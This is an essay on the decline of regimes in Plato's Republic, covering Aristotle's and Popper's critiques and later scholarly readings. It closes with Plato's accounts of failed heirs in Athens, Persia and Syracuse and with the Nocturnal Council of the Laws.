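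The third argument is that most bodily pleasure is only relief from pain. People who have never known anything better mistake the relief for real pleasure, as someone who has climbed from the bottom to the middle might think he had reached the top. Learning fills the soul with something lasting, so its pleasure is truer.

Socrates then offers to calculate how much more pleasantly the king lives than the tyrant (587b–e). By the king he means the philosopher who rules himself. His working goes as follows:

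1. Counting from the king, the timocrat is second and the oligarch is third.
2. Counting again from the oligarch, the democrat is second and the tyrant is third.
3. The tyrant is therefore 3 × 3 = 9 places from true pleasure, and Socrates treats this as a flat, or "plane", number.
4. Making it solid means cubing it: 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

Socrates concludes that the king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant. His arithmetic is correct, but the steps are arbitrary. He counts the oligarch twice and multiplies two rankings to get nine, without explaining why. Counting the oligarch once would put the tyrant fifth, and five cubed is only 125. His only stated reason for cubing is that it shows how great the distance is.

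Socrates probably wanted 729 for its own sake. He says that it suits human life, if days, nights, months and years concern human beings, and Jowett's version of Plato adds that it is nearly the number of days and nights in a year. The Roman writer Censorinus reports that an earlier thinker, the Pythagorean philosopher Philolaus, gave the year 364½ days, which makes exactly 729 days and nights, and also used a longer cycle of 729 months. On that calendar, the king is better off than the tyrant by one measure of pleasure for every day and every night of the year. Glaucon calls the calculation amazing and does not check it.

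## Is the order of decline a law of history?

Socrates ends his story with the tyrant and never says what happens to the city next. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that if regimes change in a fixed order, tyranny ought to turn back into the best city, so that the changes form a circle (1316a). Real tyrannies follow no such rule, and Aristotle suspected that Plato kept silent because he had no good answer. The historian Polybius later described a full circle of regimes.

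Aristotle assumed that Plato meant to describe how constitutions change in the real world. Other readers think that Book VIII classifies bad regimes, or that it is mainly about bad people. Counterexamples from Greek history can refute Plato if he was stating a law of history, but not if he was ranking kinds of lives.

### Aristotle's counterexamples

The historical reading has a fair amount of support in the text. Socrates tells the story in chronological order, gives Sparta and Crete as real examples of the first bad regime, and calls tyranny the last disease of a city (544c). Much of the detail also comes from Greek politics.

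Aristotle objects that Plato has the best city turn into something like Sparta, the next constitution on his list, when constitutions more often change into their opposites. He says that democracies become oligarchies more often than they fall under one man's rule. Plato had seen this change in Athens, where oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 BC and again in 404, though the democrats soon recovered power both times.

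Tyrannies have given way to several kinds of regime. At Sicyon, Myron's tyranny was followed by another, that of Cleisthenes. Antileon's tyranny at Chalcis became an oligarchy, that of Gelo's family at Syracuse became a democracy, and that of Charilaus at Sparta became an aristocracy. Oligarchies have also turned into tyrannies without first becoming democracies. Aristotle says that most of the old oligarchies in Sicily did so, and he names the tyrants Panaetius at Leontini and Cleander at Gela, as well as Anaxilaus at Rhegium, across the strait in Italy.

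Aristotle also thinks Plato gets the causes wrong. He argues that rich men set up oligarchies because they think it unfair for people who own nothing to have an equal share in the city, not because officials love money. He points out that many oligarchies forbade their officials to do business, while Carthage allowed it and had never had a revolution.

Plato blames the fall of oligarchy on spendthrifts ruined by interest, as if nearly everyone had started out rich. Aristotle answers that ruined leaders cause trouble, but nothing remarkable happens when other people lose their money. Even the ruined leaders are no more likely to bring about a democracy than some other regime. An oligarchy can fall when nobody has become poorer, because the poor have grown more numerous, and a democracy can fall because the rich pay attention to politics while the people neglect it. Men also rebel when others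 insult them or shut them out of office. Aristotle also complains that Plato writes as if oligarchy and democracy each had only one form.

Plato has a partial defence. Socrates says that he is describing only the most distinct regimes and that others, such as hereditary and purchased kingships, fall somewhere between them (544d). Plato may also have meant the order as a tendency. If each of the four steps were the likeliest change and happened 70% of the time, only about 24% of cities (0.7⁴) would go through all four in order, so there would be many exceptions even if Plato were right about every step.

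But Aristotle says that some of the opposite changes are more common, which would refute even the weaker claim that the order is a tendency. Although he gives no figures, ancient writers credit him and his pupils with accounts of 158 constitutions, so he was better placed to judge than anyone else at the time.

Aristotle's remarks on how long tyrannies last make Plato's silence about what follows tyranny more awkward. He ranks tyranny with oligarchy as the shortest-lived of regimes. The longest tyranny he knew of, at Sicyon, lasted a hundred years because its rulers treated their subjects moderately and mostly obeyed the laws. He even advises tyrants to act like stewards of the city, so that they stay in power longer and become at least "half-virtuous". So the regime Plato puts last was among the least stable, and it could change for the better.

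### Popper's law of decay

The Viennese philosopher Karl Popper gave the most famous modern version of the historical reading in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He decided to write the book in March 1938, on the day he learned that the Nazis had invaded Austria, and he wrote it as a refugee in New Zealand. Popper wanted to understand where totalitarianism came from. He blamed "historicism", the belief that history obeys laws that let people predict the future, and he thought Plato was one of its founders.

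Popper begins with Plato's Forms, the perfect and unchanging patterns that visible things copy. A good copy changes very little at first, but every change makes it less like its Form and so easier to change again. Popper calls this a law of increasing corruptibility. It makes decay more and more likely without ruling out exceptions.

He then applies the law to cities. The best city is the closest copy of the ideal, and its history is like the course of an illness. A doctor's account of an illness describes the typical case, which some patients do not follow, so Popper's reading of Plato is compatible with a few of Aristotle's counterexamples. It can also explain what might follow tyranny. In the *Laws* the main speaker asks for a city under a young tyrant who has the luck to meet a great lawgiver, because such a city could reform quickly. On this reading, Plato thought all change dangerous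 except a change in something bad.

Popper thinks the first step of the decline was the hardest for Plato to explain, since a perfect city should contain nothing that could ruin it. In his reading, Plato explained it through biology. The rulers breed their own class by "calculation aided by perception", and because perception is never exact, the stock deteriorates. The rulers then differ in nature and quarrel, and class war drives every later change. Popper concludes that Plato's whole theory of history rests on racial degeneration.

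Popper derived Plato's politics from the idea that change means decay, so the remedy is to stop change. The city must keep its classes strictly apart, reserve weapons and education for the rulers, censor new ideas and supply its own needs. Popper considered this programme fundamentally the same as modern totalitarianism. He still admired Plato as a sociologist, especially for seeing the economic interests behind political conflict long before Marx.

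One part of Popper's account conflicts with a passage he translates. He says that the rulers of the first city fell into error because nobody had trained them in mathematics and dialectic, and that the marriage number was a secret that could have saved them. But in his translation the Muses speak of "the rulers of the city whom you have trained", and the only training Socrates has described for rulers is the long course in mathematics and dialectic, so the rulers who get the marriages wrong are philosophers.

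### How Plato's defenders answered

Klosko (1996), in *Popper's Plato*, reviews the quarrel that followed. The classicist G. C. Field called the charge of historicism "wholly false" and thought Popper had put Plato on trial for heresy. Ronald Levinson replied to Popper in the 674-page *In Defense of Plato*.

The best evidence against a law of decline is in the *Laws*, where Plato sketches the growth of civilisation after a great disaster. Levinson pointed out that the Dorian monarchy improves in this history. At Sparta a second king, a council of elders and a board of overseers each limited royal power (691b–692c). Plato is unlikely to have praised Sparta for improving if he believed that every city declines from a perfect beginning.

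Levinson also found that Popper had mistaken the Forms for the ancestors of visible things, which would make the earliest things the best. In the *Timaeus*, however, a divine craftsman makes the world using the Forms as models. Popper admitted the error in a note to his second edition but, as Klosko observes, left the theory of history in his main text unchanged.

A further difficulty is that in Popper's own summary of the *Statesman*, lawless democracy deteriorates into lawless oligarchy and then into tyranny, whereas in the *Republic* oligarchy comes before democracy. If Plato had believed he had found the law of political decay, he would presumably have kept its stages in the same order.

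The charge of racism depends on how the rulers test the metals. Klosko takes racism to mean distributing offices and other goods by race when another standard is appropriate, as when an orchestra turns away good musicians because of their ancestry. He grants that Plato believed in inherited superiority and wanted to keep the guardians' stock "pure". But the god's first command to the rulers is to place each child by the quality of its soul, whatever its birth. Popper claimed that Plato later withdrew the promise to promote gifted children of the lower class. Klosko checked the two passages in the *Republic* that Popper cited and found no withdrawal in either. One of them is the Muses' speech, where the city falls after its rulers lose the ability to test the metals.

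In 1961 Popper answered that a few exceptions would make no difference, since modern totalitarians allowed exceptions too. Klosko replies that even a few exceptions show that Plato's aim was not racial purity. Klosko is right about the aim, but Popper has a point about practice. Nobody in Books VIII and IX promotes a farmer's child, and if rulers seldom used the rule allowing such promotions, the ruling class would still be hereditary.

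Race also explains too little of the decline. Breeding goes wrong only at the first step, where the quarrel the Muses describe begins with mixed natures. Socrates says that the timocratic man is not bad by nature, and the sons after him go wrong through bad company, a father's ruin or a miserly upbringing. In the later regimes, Socrates blames property, debt and education.

Plato also does not treat the later steps as unavoidable. The oligarchs could have restrained the lenders by law but chose not to. This supports Vavouras and Mitrou (2025), who accuse Popper of distorting Plato and reject the idea that unseen forces beyond human control determine everything in Plato's politics. The fertile periods in the Muses' speech may still be such a force.

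Popper's critics concede that he was right about Plato's dislike of change. Plato's spokesman in the *Laws* praises Egypt for keeping its art the same for ten thousand years. Klosko thinks that Plato wanted to keep good arrangements unchanged once a city had them, for reasons other than a theory of history. Plato believed that people become virtuous only under very close control, so he wanted to protect the institutions that exercised it. But rulers who regard every change as a danger will find it hard to fix their method of choosing successors if it stops working.

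### The regimes as a system

If the order is not a law of history, Plato may have derived it from his theory of the soul. Enache takes this view and rejects the common opinion that Books VIII and IX are a confusing narrative with no structure. For Enache, the three parts of the city and the soul explain why Plato has exactly four bad regimes, why he chose these four, and why they come in this order.

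Plato can derive four bad regimes from three parts of the soul because he distinguishes between kinds of appetite. Reason rules in Kallipolis and spirit in the timocracy, so appetite must account for the other three regimes. Necessary appetites rule the oligarchic man, and a lawless passion rules the tyrannical man. The democratic man comes between them because he indulges all his desires in turn. The scheme is weakest in his case, since commentators disagree about whether appetite rules him at all.

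Boone (2011), in *The Unity of the Virtues and the Degeneration of Kallipolis*, argues that each step in the city's decline destroys one of the four virtues named in Book IV (wisdom, courage, moderation and justice) and leaves a poor imitation of another in charge. F. V. Merriman had noticed the match between the virtues and the steps in 1915, but Boone works it out in detail.

| Regime | Virtue lost at this step | Imitation that remains | Highest aim |
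|---|---|---|---|
| Timocracy | Wisdom | Courage in defence of the wrong things | Honour |
| Oligarchy | Courage | Moderation by force | Money |
| Democracy | Moderation | Justice as equal treatment for everything | Equality |
| Tyranny | Justice | None | Sexual pleasure |

This version explains how one step leads to another. In Book IV, courage means holding on to correct beliefs about what to fear, and wisdom supplies those beliefs. A timocrat is still brave, but without wisdom he fears disgrace more than anything else. Boone contrasts him with Odysseus, whom Socrates praises for controlling his anger while living as a beggar in his own house (390d), a shame the timocrat could not have borne. Because the timocrat's courage protects nothing of real value, it gives way to the love of money.

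The oligarch then holds down most of his desires by force, and they are ready to break out. His city has also lost its courage, as the poor discover in battle. Democracy follows, and its citizens treat all pleasures and one another as equal, regardless of merit. They keep a little shame until the tyrannical man gets rid of it.

Boone's pattern is neater than the text. The timocracy begins when the rulers enslave the farmers and craftsmen, their former friends. That is a gross injustice, and it ends the agreement about who should rule, which Book IV calls moderation in a city. All four virtues therefore suffer at the first step. Boone accepts that justice has been failing for some time before it disappears, and that the surviving virtues are already imperfect. The table records when each virtue finally disappears, which is partly a matter of judgement.

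Any systematic reading also has to explain why a city would pass through the regimes in order, since ranking them from best to worst doesn't imply that it would. Boone can explain the early steps, because misguided courage plausibly turns into greed. But the scheme allows an oligarchy to lose its moderation and its justice at the same time, as the Sicilian oligarchies Aristotle mentions seem to have done when they fell to tyrants.

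### The regimes as a study of character

Shorey cautions in his notes to Plato that Book VIII describes departures from an ideal, not a historical process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view that the *Republic* centres on ethics supports his reading, as does Johnstone's description of this part of the work as an account of four main kinds of vice.

On this reading, Plato had a good reason to stop at tyranny. The survey is a search for the most unjust man, and it ends once Socrates finds him. What happens to the tyrant's city later would add nothing to the comparison. The reading also explains why Plato includes the fathers and sons, who would be out of place in a history of constitutions. And if some of the account is satire, as the donkeys who refuse to make way for anyone suggest, there is less reason to complain that it misdescribes Athens.

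Plato seems to have cared about how cities go wrong, even if he cared more about people. He included much more politics than a study of character needs. He could have described greed without a rule about who bears the risk of a loan, and shown that a tyrant is miserable without explaining how the tyrant gets his bodyguard. Satire explains why Plato exaggerates, but not why one regime grows out of another.

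### Does a city take its character from its citizens?

How closely the two subjects are connected depends on Socrates' claim that constitutions come from the characters of citizens (544d–e). In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams showed how hard the claim is to apply. If a city is just because its people are just, then reason must rule in its people, since that is what makes a person just. But the farmers and craftsmen, who are most of the population, correspond to appetite, and Socrates says that people whose own reason is weak should obey someone else's (590c–d). Kallipolis would then be a just city in which most people are not just.

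Williams considered solving the problem by counting only the character of the leading citizens. This fits the decline fairly well, because Socrates says that regimes change when the ruling class divides. But it works badly for democracy, because the democratic city contains every type of character. Its citizens cannot all resemble the democratic man, and it is hard to say why those who do should count as its leaders.

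G. R. F. Ferrari's *City and Soul in Plato's Republic* (2003) treats the analogy between city and soul mainly as a comparison of structures. If so, the family stories do not explain the political ones. A son turns to money because a court has ruined his father, while a city turns to money because its rulers envy one another's houses. On this reading, Plato pairs the two because they have the same structure.

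Ferrari's reading removes Williams's puzzle, but it makes 544d–e hard to take at face value. Plato shows character shaping the constitution at both ends of the decline, first in the badly born rulers and finally in the crowd of tyrannical men who create a tyrant. Debt and rivalry explain more of the middle steps, where the sons are closer to illustrations than causes.

Aristotle's examples show that regimes need not follow one another in Plato's order, but they do not refute the first step in Plato's account, that a city cannot survive when its rulers cannot recognise good successors.

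### A warning or a standard

Readers also disagree about what the fall implies about Kallipolis itself. Kippes (2025), in *Utopianism and Plato's Republic*, divides them into two camps. The traditional camp reads Kallipolis as Plato's serious proposal for the ideal city, while the ironic camp, which follows Leo Strauss and Allan Bloom, reads it as a warning against such proposals. Bloom argues that the city is impossible because it would have to deny human nature and expel everyone over the age of ten. He thinks anyone who understands this will be less angry at existing, imperfect governments and will settle for moderate reform.

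The Muses' speech gives some support to reading the decline as a warning against utopias, since the plan fails where it interferes most with ordinary life. But such a warning should show that people who try to build a utopia end up worse off than people who do not. In Book VIII the failed ideal becomes a timocracy, which Socrates ranks above every other existing regime. Only the farmers and craftsmen could reasonably say that the experiment had ruined them, because they lose their freedom in the change to timocracy.

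Kippes also rejects the traditional reading, because a utopia is supposed to have left political conflict behind and Kallipolis ends in conflict. He adds that a model ought to be more stable than any attempt to realise it, so a model that decays cannot guide anyone. He also borrows an objection from Christopher Bobonich, who doubts that people without a philosophical education could appreciate what is truly valuable. If they cannot, philosophers could make them obey without being able to give them a good life.

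The objection about decay is less serious than it sounds, because it applies to a city that people built from the description in Books II to VII, not to the description itself. Kippes discusses a similar distinction in the work of Myles Burnyeat, who argued that Kallipolis is not a Form, because it has a history and Forms do not. For Burnyeat, it is an imagined example that helps us understand justice. Plato never promises that the example would last forever, and Thomas More coined the word "utopia", which suggests a place beyond politics, only in 1516.

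Kippes thinks the ideal is always shaped by the people looking for it. Socrates first describes a simple city in which people eat plain food and want nothing more. Glaucon calls it a city of pigs and asks for couches and better dishes (372c–d). Socrates says that the simple city was the healthy one, but he agrees to study a feverish one. Kallipolis is what remains after he has purged the feverish city, so it is an ideal city for someone with Glaucon's tastes.

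Following the political theorist Jill Frank, Kippes argues that the philosopher-rulers are not real philosophers, because their training compels them to pursue wisdom when love of truth should have led them to it. He concludes that people have to learn to govern themselves and that nobody can impose this on them. This is useful for thinking about succession, since pupils who have only obeyed their teachers may drop the lessons once the teachers are gone. But the danger is greater for the timocrats, whose education relied on force, than for the philosophers. Plato took such care to keep compulsion out of the philosophers' early studies that it is hard to dismiss them as fakes.

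The best evidence that the standard survives comes at the end of Book IX, after the story of the city's fall. Glaucon remarks that their city exists only in words. Socrates answers that perhaps there is a pattern of it in heaven for anyone who wants to look at it and found a city within himself. He adds that it makes no difference whether such a city exists anywhere or ever will (592b). Plato could hardly have written this if he thought the collapse had discredited the design.

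But Socrates is talking here about one person, who can follow the pattern for a lifetime without having to find a successor. The timocratic man's father did something like this. He kept his own soul in order in a badly governed city, but he failed to pass that order on to his son.

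## Failed heirs in Athens, Persia and Syracuse, and Plato's turn to law

In other works Plato describes real counterparts of the timocratic man's father: Athenian statesmen who could not make their sons as good as themselves, and Persian kings who left an empire to sons unfit to run it. A letter that may be his describes a failed attempt to educate a tyrant of Syracuse. In his late dialogues he recommends government by law, because cities cannot count on a supply of wise rulers.

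### The sons of Athenian statesmen

In Plato's *Protagoras*, set in the late 430s BC, a young man called Hippocrates wants to study with Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, teachers who charged fees. Protagoras promises to teach him good judgement in running his household and in the city's affairs. Socrates gives two reasons for doubting that anyone can teach this (319b–320b).

The first comes from the Athenian assembly. When it discusses a building or a ship, it sends for builders or shipwrights and shouts down anyone else who tries to advise, however rich or well born. But a smith or a merchant may speak about how to govern the city, and nobody asks who taught him. So the Athenians seem to believe that the subject has no teachers.

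Socrates also observes that the best citizens cannot pass on their own excellence. Pericles, who led Athens for many years, had his sons taught well in every subject for which he could find a teacher. But he neither taught them his own field nor sent them to anyone else to learn it, and they wandered like sacred oxen, grazing on whatever goodness they happened to find. Pericles was also the guardian of Cleinias, and moved him to another household for fear that his older brother Alcibiades would be a bad influence. Within six months Cleinias was back with Alcibiades, because nobody knew what to do with him.

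In the *Protagoras*, Plato places both of Pericles' sons among the men who follow Protagoras as he walks up and down (315a). Protagoras says kindly that there is still hope for them, since they are young. Plato's readers would have known that both died in the plague a few years later.

Plato gives more examples in the *Meno* (93a–94e), where Socrates questions Anytus, a politician who later helped to prosecute him. Anytus thinks that any Athenian gentleman can teach virtue, having learned it from the gentlemen before him. Socrates responds by asking about the sons of such men. Themistocles, who commanded the Athenian fleet against Persia, had his son Cleophantus taught to throw javelins while standing on a horse, but nobody ever thought Cleophantus his father's equal. Aristides gave his son Lysimachus the best schooling in Athens, with no better result. Thucydides, a rival of Pericles and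 not the historian, made his two sons the finest wrestlers in the city. Socrates argues that a father who paid for wrestling lessons would also have taught his sons goodness, which would have cost him nothing, if it could be taught. Anytus warns Socrates to be careful about speaking ill of people, and drops out of the conversation.

Socrates treats Cleophantus's riding as proof that there was nothing wrong with his nature, but a person can be naturally good at balancing on a horse without being naturally good at politics.

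### If virtue has no teachers

Socrates then argues that virtue cannot be taught (95a–96c). Any teachable subject must have teachers and pupils. The sophists claim to teach virtue, but few people accept them as its teachers, and Gorgias, one of the best known, laughs at the claim. Good men disagree about whether virtue can be taught, and the poet Theognis contradicts himself on the point. People so confused about a subject are not teachers of it, so virtue has no teachers and therefore no pupils.

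The first premise is too strong, because a subject can be teachable before anyone knows how to teach it. Socrates shows at most that Athens in his day had no reliable method. The long course of study in the *Republic* is Plato's attempt to supply one.

At the end of the *Meno*, Socrates suggests that the statesmen governed well by true opinion, not knowledge, and could not explain their opinions to their sons (97a–100a). A man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers as well as a man who knows it. But true opinions tend to run away, like the statues of Daedalus, which were said to walk off unless tied down. A person ties an opinion down by working out why it is true. A statesman who could make another man a statesman, Socrates says, would be like a living man among shadows.

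The philosophers of Kallipolis are supposed to be statesmen of this kind. They know the reasons for what they do, and they must educate others like themselves before they die. This explanation also fits the fathers of Book VIII, such as the miser who taught his son thrift without giving him a reason to stay thrifty in prosperity.

### Protagoras's answer

Protagoras replies with a myth and an argument (320c–328d). In the myth, Prometheus steals fire and the crafts for human beings, but they still wrong one another so badly that they cannot live together in cities. Zeus sends Hermes to bring them respect and a sense of right. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus says to give them to everyone, because otherwise cities could not exist. On this view, the Athenians are right to let a smith advise them on politics.

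Protagoras thinks that people learn to be just, rather than being just by nature. Nobody punishes a man for being small or ugly, but people do punish injustice. A sensible person punishes to prevent further offences, since he cannot undo what has been done. This makes sense only if people can learn to be just. Nurses, parents and schoolmasters teach them from infancy, and the city continues the lessons through its laws, which Protagoras compares to the faint lines that a writing master draws for beginners to follow.

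To explain the disappointing sons, he imagines a city that could not exist unless everyone played the flute, and where everyone taught and corrected everyone else. Good players would be no more likely than bad ones to have sons who played well, because all the children would get much the same teaching and would differ only in talent. Yet even the worst player would be far better than someone who had never had a lesson.

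Some invented scores show how this works. Suppose teaching is worth 60 points and talent up to 20. If only good fathers taught their sons, a taught boy with no talent would score 60 and an untaught genius 20, so goodness would run in families. If everyone teaches everyone, all the boys get the 60 points. A father with 20 points for talent then scores 80, and his son with 5 scores 65. The son may be among the worst in Athens, but he still scores well above any untaught man, who can reach only 20.

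The argument assumes that talent does not run in families. If fathers passed on even part of it, the sons of good players would play better on average, though many would still disappoint their fathers. With that correction, Protagoras explains ordinary decency well, and a city needs only that from most of its citizens. He is less convincing about Pericles, whose excellence lay in leadership. Protagoras had promised to teach Hippocrates this kind of skill, but he ends up attributing differences in it to inborn talent. The rulers of Kallipolis tried to control such talent by arranging births.

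His theory also has a danger that he does not discuss. If everyone teaches, everyone passes on whatever the city happens to honour. The timocratic man learned from his mother, the household slaves and the talk in the streets to look down on his father.

### Two kings of Persia

Plato sets the *Laws* on Crete, where an unnamed Athenian talks with Cleinias, a Cretan, and Megillus, a Spartan. The Athenian offers a detailed guess, a kind of "divination" in R. G. Bury's translation (1926), about why the Persian monarchy declined (694c–695e).

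The Athenian admires Cyrus, who founded the Persian empire in the sixth century BC, for giving his subjects some freedom and letting anyone with good advice speak up. But Cyrus spent his life on campaign and left his children to the women and eunuchs of the court, who let nobody oppose the boys and made everyone praise whatever the boys said or did. Cyrus kept adding herds and peoples to the inheritance without noticing that his heirs were not learning his trade, which the Athenian compares to that of tough shepherds who can sleep in the open. After Cyrus died, his son Cambyses killed the other son because he could not bear to have an equal. Cambyses then went mad with drink and debauchery and lost the throne to a usurper.

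Darius won the empire back with six companions. He was not a king's son and had not grown up in luxury. He shared out power, passed laws that gave the Persians some equality, and conquered as much land as Cyrus had left behind. But he brought up Xerxes just as Cyrus had brought up Cambyses, and the Athenian reproaches him for not learning from Cyrus's mistake. Xerxes met much the same misfortune as Cambyses. Since then, the Athenian says, hardly any Persian king has been great except in title.

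The Athenian blames the Persian princes' failure on the life that the sons of very rich kings usually lead, which he says can never produce an outstanding man of any age (696a), and not on luck or birth. The princes go wrong through their education alone, whereas the first bad rulers of Kallipolis are fully educated but have poor natures.

The comparison is not a fair test of upbringing, because Cyrus and Darius won power against rivals, which takes ability, while Cambyses and Xerxes inherited it. Sons would usually look worse than such fathers even with the same schooling. The Athenian also overstates the decline, since Cambyses conquered Egypt and the empire lasted about 135 years after Xerxes died. Many modern historians suspect that the usurper really was Cyrus's younger son, and that Darius invented the impostor to justify killing him. Upbringing alone did not decide who ruled either,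 because a Persian king could choose among his sons. Herodotus says that Darius passed over his eldest son for Xerxes, persuaded by the argument that Xerxes was the eldest born since he took the throne. That argument still rested on birth, whereas the rulers of Kallipolis had to judge a child's soul, whatever its birth.

### An attempt to educate a tyrant

Plato's *Letter Seven*, the longest of the thirteen letters that survive under his name, addresses the friends of Dion, a Syracusan nobleman, soon after Dion's murder in 354 BC. Its writer, speaking as Plato, says that he first went to Sicily at about forty and that Dion took to his ideas more keenly than any young man he had met. The tyrant Dionysius I then ruled Syracuse. When he died in 367, his son Dionysius II succeeded him, and Dion begged Plato to return. Dion argued that the young ruler was interested in philosophy and that there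 might never be a better chance to unite philosophy and power in one person.

Plato doubted that a young man's enthusiasm would last. But he went to Syracuse, partly because he was ashamed to seem a man of mere words and partly because he thought persuading one person might be enough to achieve everything (328b–c).

Plato found the court full of slander against Dion. In about the fourth month Dionysius accused Dion of plotting against him and sent him away in a small boat. He kept Plato in the citadel and wanted him to think more highly of him than of Dion, but avoided the studies that might have earned Plato's esteem. The letter traces this to Dionysius's upbringing, since his father had given him neither an education nor suitable company (332c–d). The elder Dionysius had trusted nobody and could not turn even the younger brothers he had raised and enriched into dependable partners.

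Plato went back to Syracuse in 361, after reports that Dionysius had made astonishing progress in philosophy. This time he applied a test, which he recommends for tyrants in particular (340b–341b). The teacher explains how long the course is and how much work and daily discipline it requires. A born philosopher feels at once that no other life is worth living. Other people decide the course is impossible for them, or persuade themselves they have already heard enough. Dionysius claimed he already knew the most important points, and Plato heard that he later wrote a book about them.

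This is a small-scale version of the testing of the metals, and the result was clear. But the elders of Kallipolis test candidates before giving them power, whereas Dionysius had already been tyrant for six years when he failed, and he suffered no consequences for failing.

The letter also explains why books cannot replace a teacher. Understanding comes suddenly, after long discussion and a shared life, like fire from a leaping spark (341c–d). If so, each generation of philosophers has to teach the next in person, and books could not restore that understanding if one generation failed to pass it on.

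Dion, the good pupil, returned and drove Dionysius out, but he brought with him two Athenian brothers whom he knew through hospitality and religious initiations rather than philosophy. They turned against him and stood guard for his murderers (333e–334a).

Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote the letter. Ancient readers accepted it, its style resembles that of his last dialogues, and the writer knows Sicilian politics well. But ancient authors wrote many letters in the names of famous men, and some of the other twelve letters attributed to Plato are probably forgeries. Aristotle discusses Dion and Dionysius without mentioning any connection to Plato. Michael Frede argued that Plato would not have put his hopes in a philosopher in power while he was writing the *Laws*. Christopher Bobonich and Katherine Meadows call the letter's authenticity a dubious assumption in *Plato's Laws* (2026),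 their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Whether Plato wrote the letter matters a great deal for his biography but less for his political theory. The letter's main advice to Dion's friends is that cities should be subject to laws rather than to human masters (334c), and Plato reaches much the same conclusion in two dialogues that nearly everyone accepts as his.

### Why law comes second

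In Harold Fowler's translation of Plato's *Statesman* (1925), the main speaker, a visitor from Elea in Italy, holds that a true ruler should follow his knowledge rather than written rules, as a ship's captain or a doctor does. He imagines a city so suspicious of captains and doctors that its assembly votes on how to sail and how to treat the sick, writes down the results and picks people by lot to carry them out. Anyone may prosecute these people for departing from the rules, and the law forbids research. His young companion agrees that every art would perish and life would be unbearable (298a–299e).

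The visitor still defends written law. It would be even worse, he says, if a man put in charge by lot, with no knowledge of his own, ignored the rules for money or to do someone a favour. The rules at least come from long experience, so the second-best course is to let nobody break them (300a–c).

Cities have to accept second best because they have no suitable kings. No king grows up in a city as one does in a beehive, where the ruler stands out from birth in body and mind (301d–e). The Greeks believed the queen bee was male. Plato had already used the comparison in the *Republic*, where Socrates tells the philosophers that their city has bred them to be like kings in a hive (520b). Someone who still believed in Kallipolis could answer that, although such rulers do not appear by chance, a city can produce them on purpose.

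That answer leaves out the other half of the comparison, which is that a wise man, unlike a hive's ruler, is hard to recognise. An ignorant man can also claim to know better than the laws, and the visitor calls anyone who does this out of desire a tyrant (301b–c). Citizens who cannot tell the wise man from the ignorant one are safer if neither may override the law. The *Statesman* therefore treats how to test rulers as the unsolved problem, much as Book VIII does.

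Plato's visitor admits that written rules without knowledge are a poor foundation for a city. Any other art practised this way would come to ruin, so he finds it remarkable that some cities have lasted for ages (302a). Their survival is good evidence that a city can do without philosophers, though many other cities have sunk like ships.

In the *Laws*, Plato adds that power corrupts the people who hold it. The Athenian first applies this to the young, saying that no young soul can hold supreme power and answer to nobody without filling up with folly (691c–d). The early kings of Argos and Messene broke their oaths to respect the laws. Sparta did better because it had two lines of kings from the beginning, descended in legend from twins, and later added further checks. Plato credits a god with the double line, so a lucky birth helped to save Sparta, whereas Kallipolis falls because of unlucky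 births.

The *Laws* later extends the warning to everyone (875a–d). Even a man who fully understood the common good would end up serving himself if he had absolute power and answered to nobody. A person born with the ability to resist this would need no laws, because no law ranks above knowledge. But such people exist nowhere, or hardly anywhere, so cities must choose law.

In the Muses' account, the last good rulers of Kallipolis make an honest mistake about births and are presumably still good when they die, whereas a ruler in the *Laws* can go bad in office.

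Law helps with both problems. It restrains a ruler while he lives, and it can outlast him, since people can obey a rule without knowing the reasons for it. A mediocre generation can therefore pass good laws on to a better one, which it could not do with a skill it had never learned. The *Seventh Letter* gives Darius as an example. He raised a poor heir, but according to the letter, his laws were still preserving the Persian empire a century and a half later (332b).

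### The Nocturnal Council

Cleinias has to help found a new colony, and the Athenian designs its laws. The city, which scholars call Magnesia, has 5,040 households with private families and plots of land that nobody may sell. Its constitution mixes monarchy with democracy, an idea that Polybius later developed. Citizens fill its offices by election or a combination of election and lot, and all officials face an audit. The first elections are risky because the settlers will not know one another and will have grown up under bad laws. The Athenian expects the city to be secure only if it lasts until children raised under its laws can help choose officials.

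Laws still need people who understand what they are for. A doctor can say that he aims at health and a general that he aims at victory, but when the Athenian asks what a statesman aims at, neither of his companions can answer (963b–c). A city where nobody knows this will act at random. The Athenian therefore adds a council, usually called the Nocturnal Council in English, that meets every day between dawn and sunrise, when people are free from other business.

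The senior members are the ten oldest "guardians of the laws" (a board of elected officials aged at least fifty), the present and past heads of education, and citizens who have won the highest awards for virtue. Some are "observers", men over fifty whom the city has sent abroad to study other people's laws. When they return, the Council examines them to learn what they found and to check that their findings have not corrupted them. The Athenian values these journeys because a few inspired people turn up even in badly run cities, and conversation with them may improve Magnesia's laws (951b–c).

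Each senior member also brings a younger companion, who is between thirty and forty in Plato's first account of the Council (951d–e). In the second account, the senior member chooses someone suitable by nature and training and proposes him to the others (961a–b). The young man joins if they approve; otherwise they keep the proposal secret, above all from him. The whole Council reprimands a senior member whose companion proves unworthy, and the city watches the young men closely, honouring those who do well and disgracing those who become worse than most (952a–b).

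The Athenian compares the city to a head. The young members are like eyes at the top, surveying everything and reporting to the old, who are like reason. The old deliberate with the young as their assistants and colleagues (964e–965a), so future leaders spend years working beside present ones. This arrangement addresses the complaint that Pericles never took his sons through his work, and it resembles the shared life that the *Seventh Letter* describes as essential.

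The members study how courage, moderation, justice and wisdom can be four things and also one, virtue. They also study the gods and the soul, with the astronomy, mathematics and music that these subjects require. The Athenian refuses to draw up a timetable because nobody can write down in advance the right time to study each subject. Even the learners cannot tell whether the time is right until they partly understand the subject (968d–e). In Kallipolis, by contrast, the rulers had fixed ages for each stage of study and a number for births.

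| | Kallipolis | Nocturnal Council |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Mainly children of arranged marriages among the guardians | Citizens aged 30 to 40 |
| Selection | The rulers test candidates from childhood | One member proposes and the rest approve |
| Penalty for choosing badly | None mentioned | Reprimand for the proposer |
| Learning to rule | Fifteen years in junior offices | Daily work beside senior members |
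| Power | Unlimited | Disputed |

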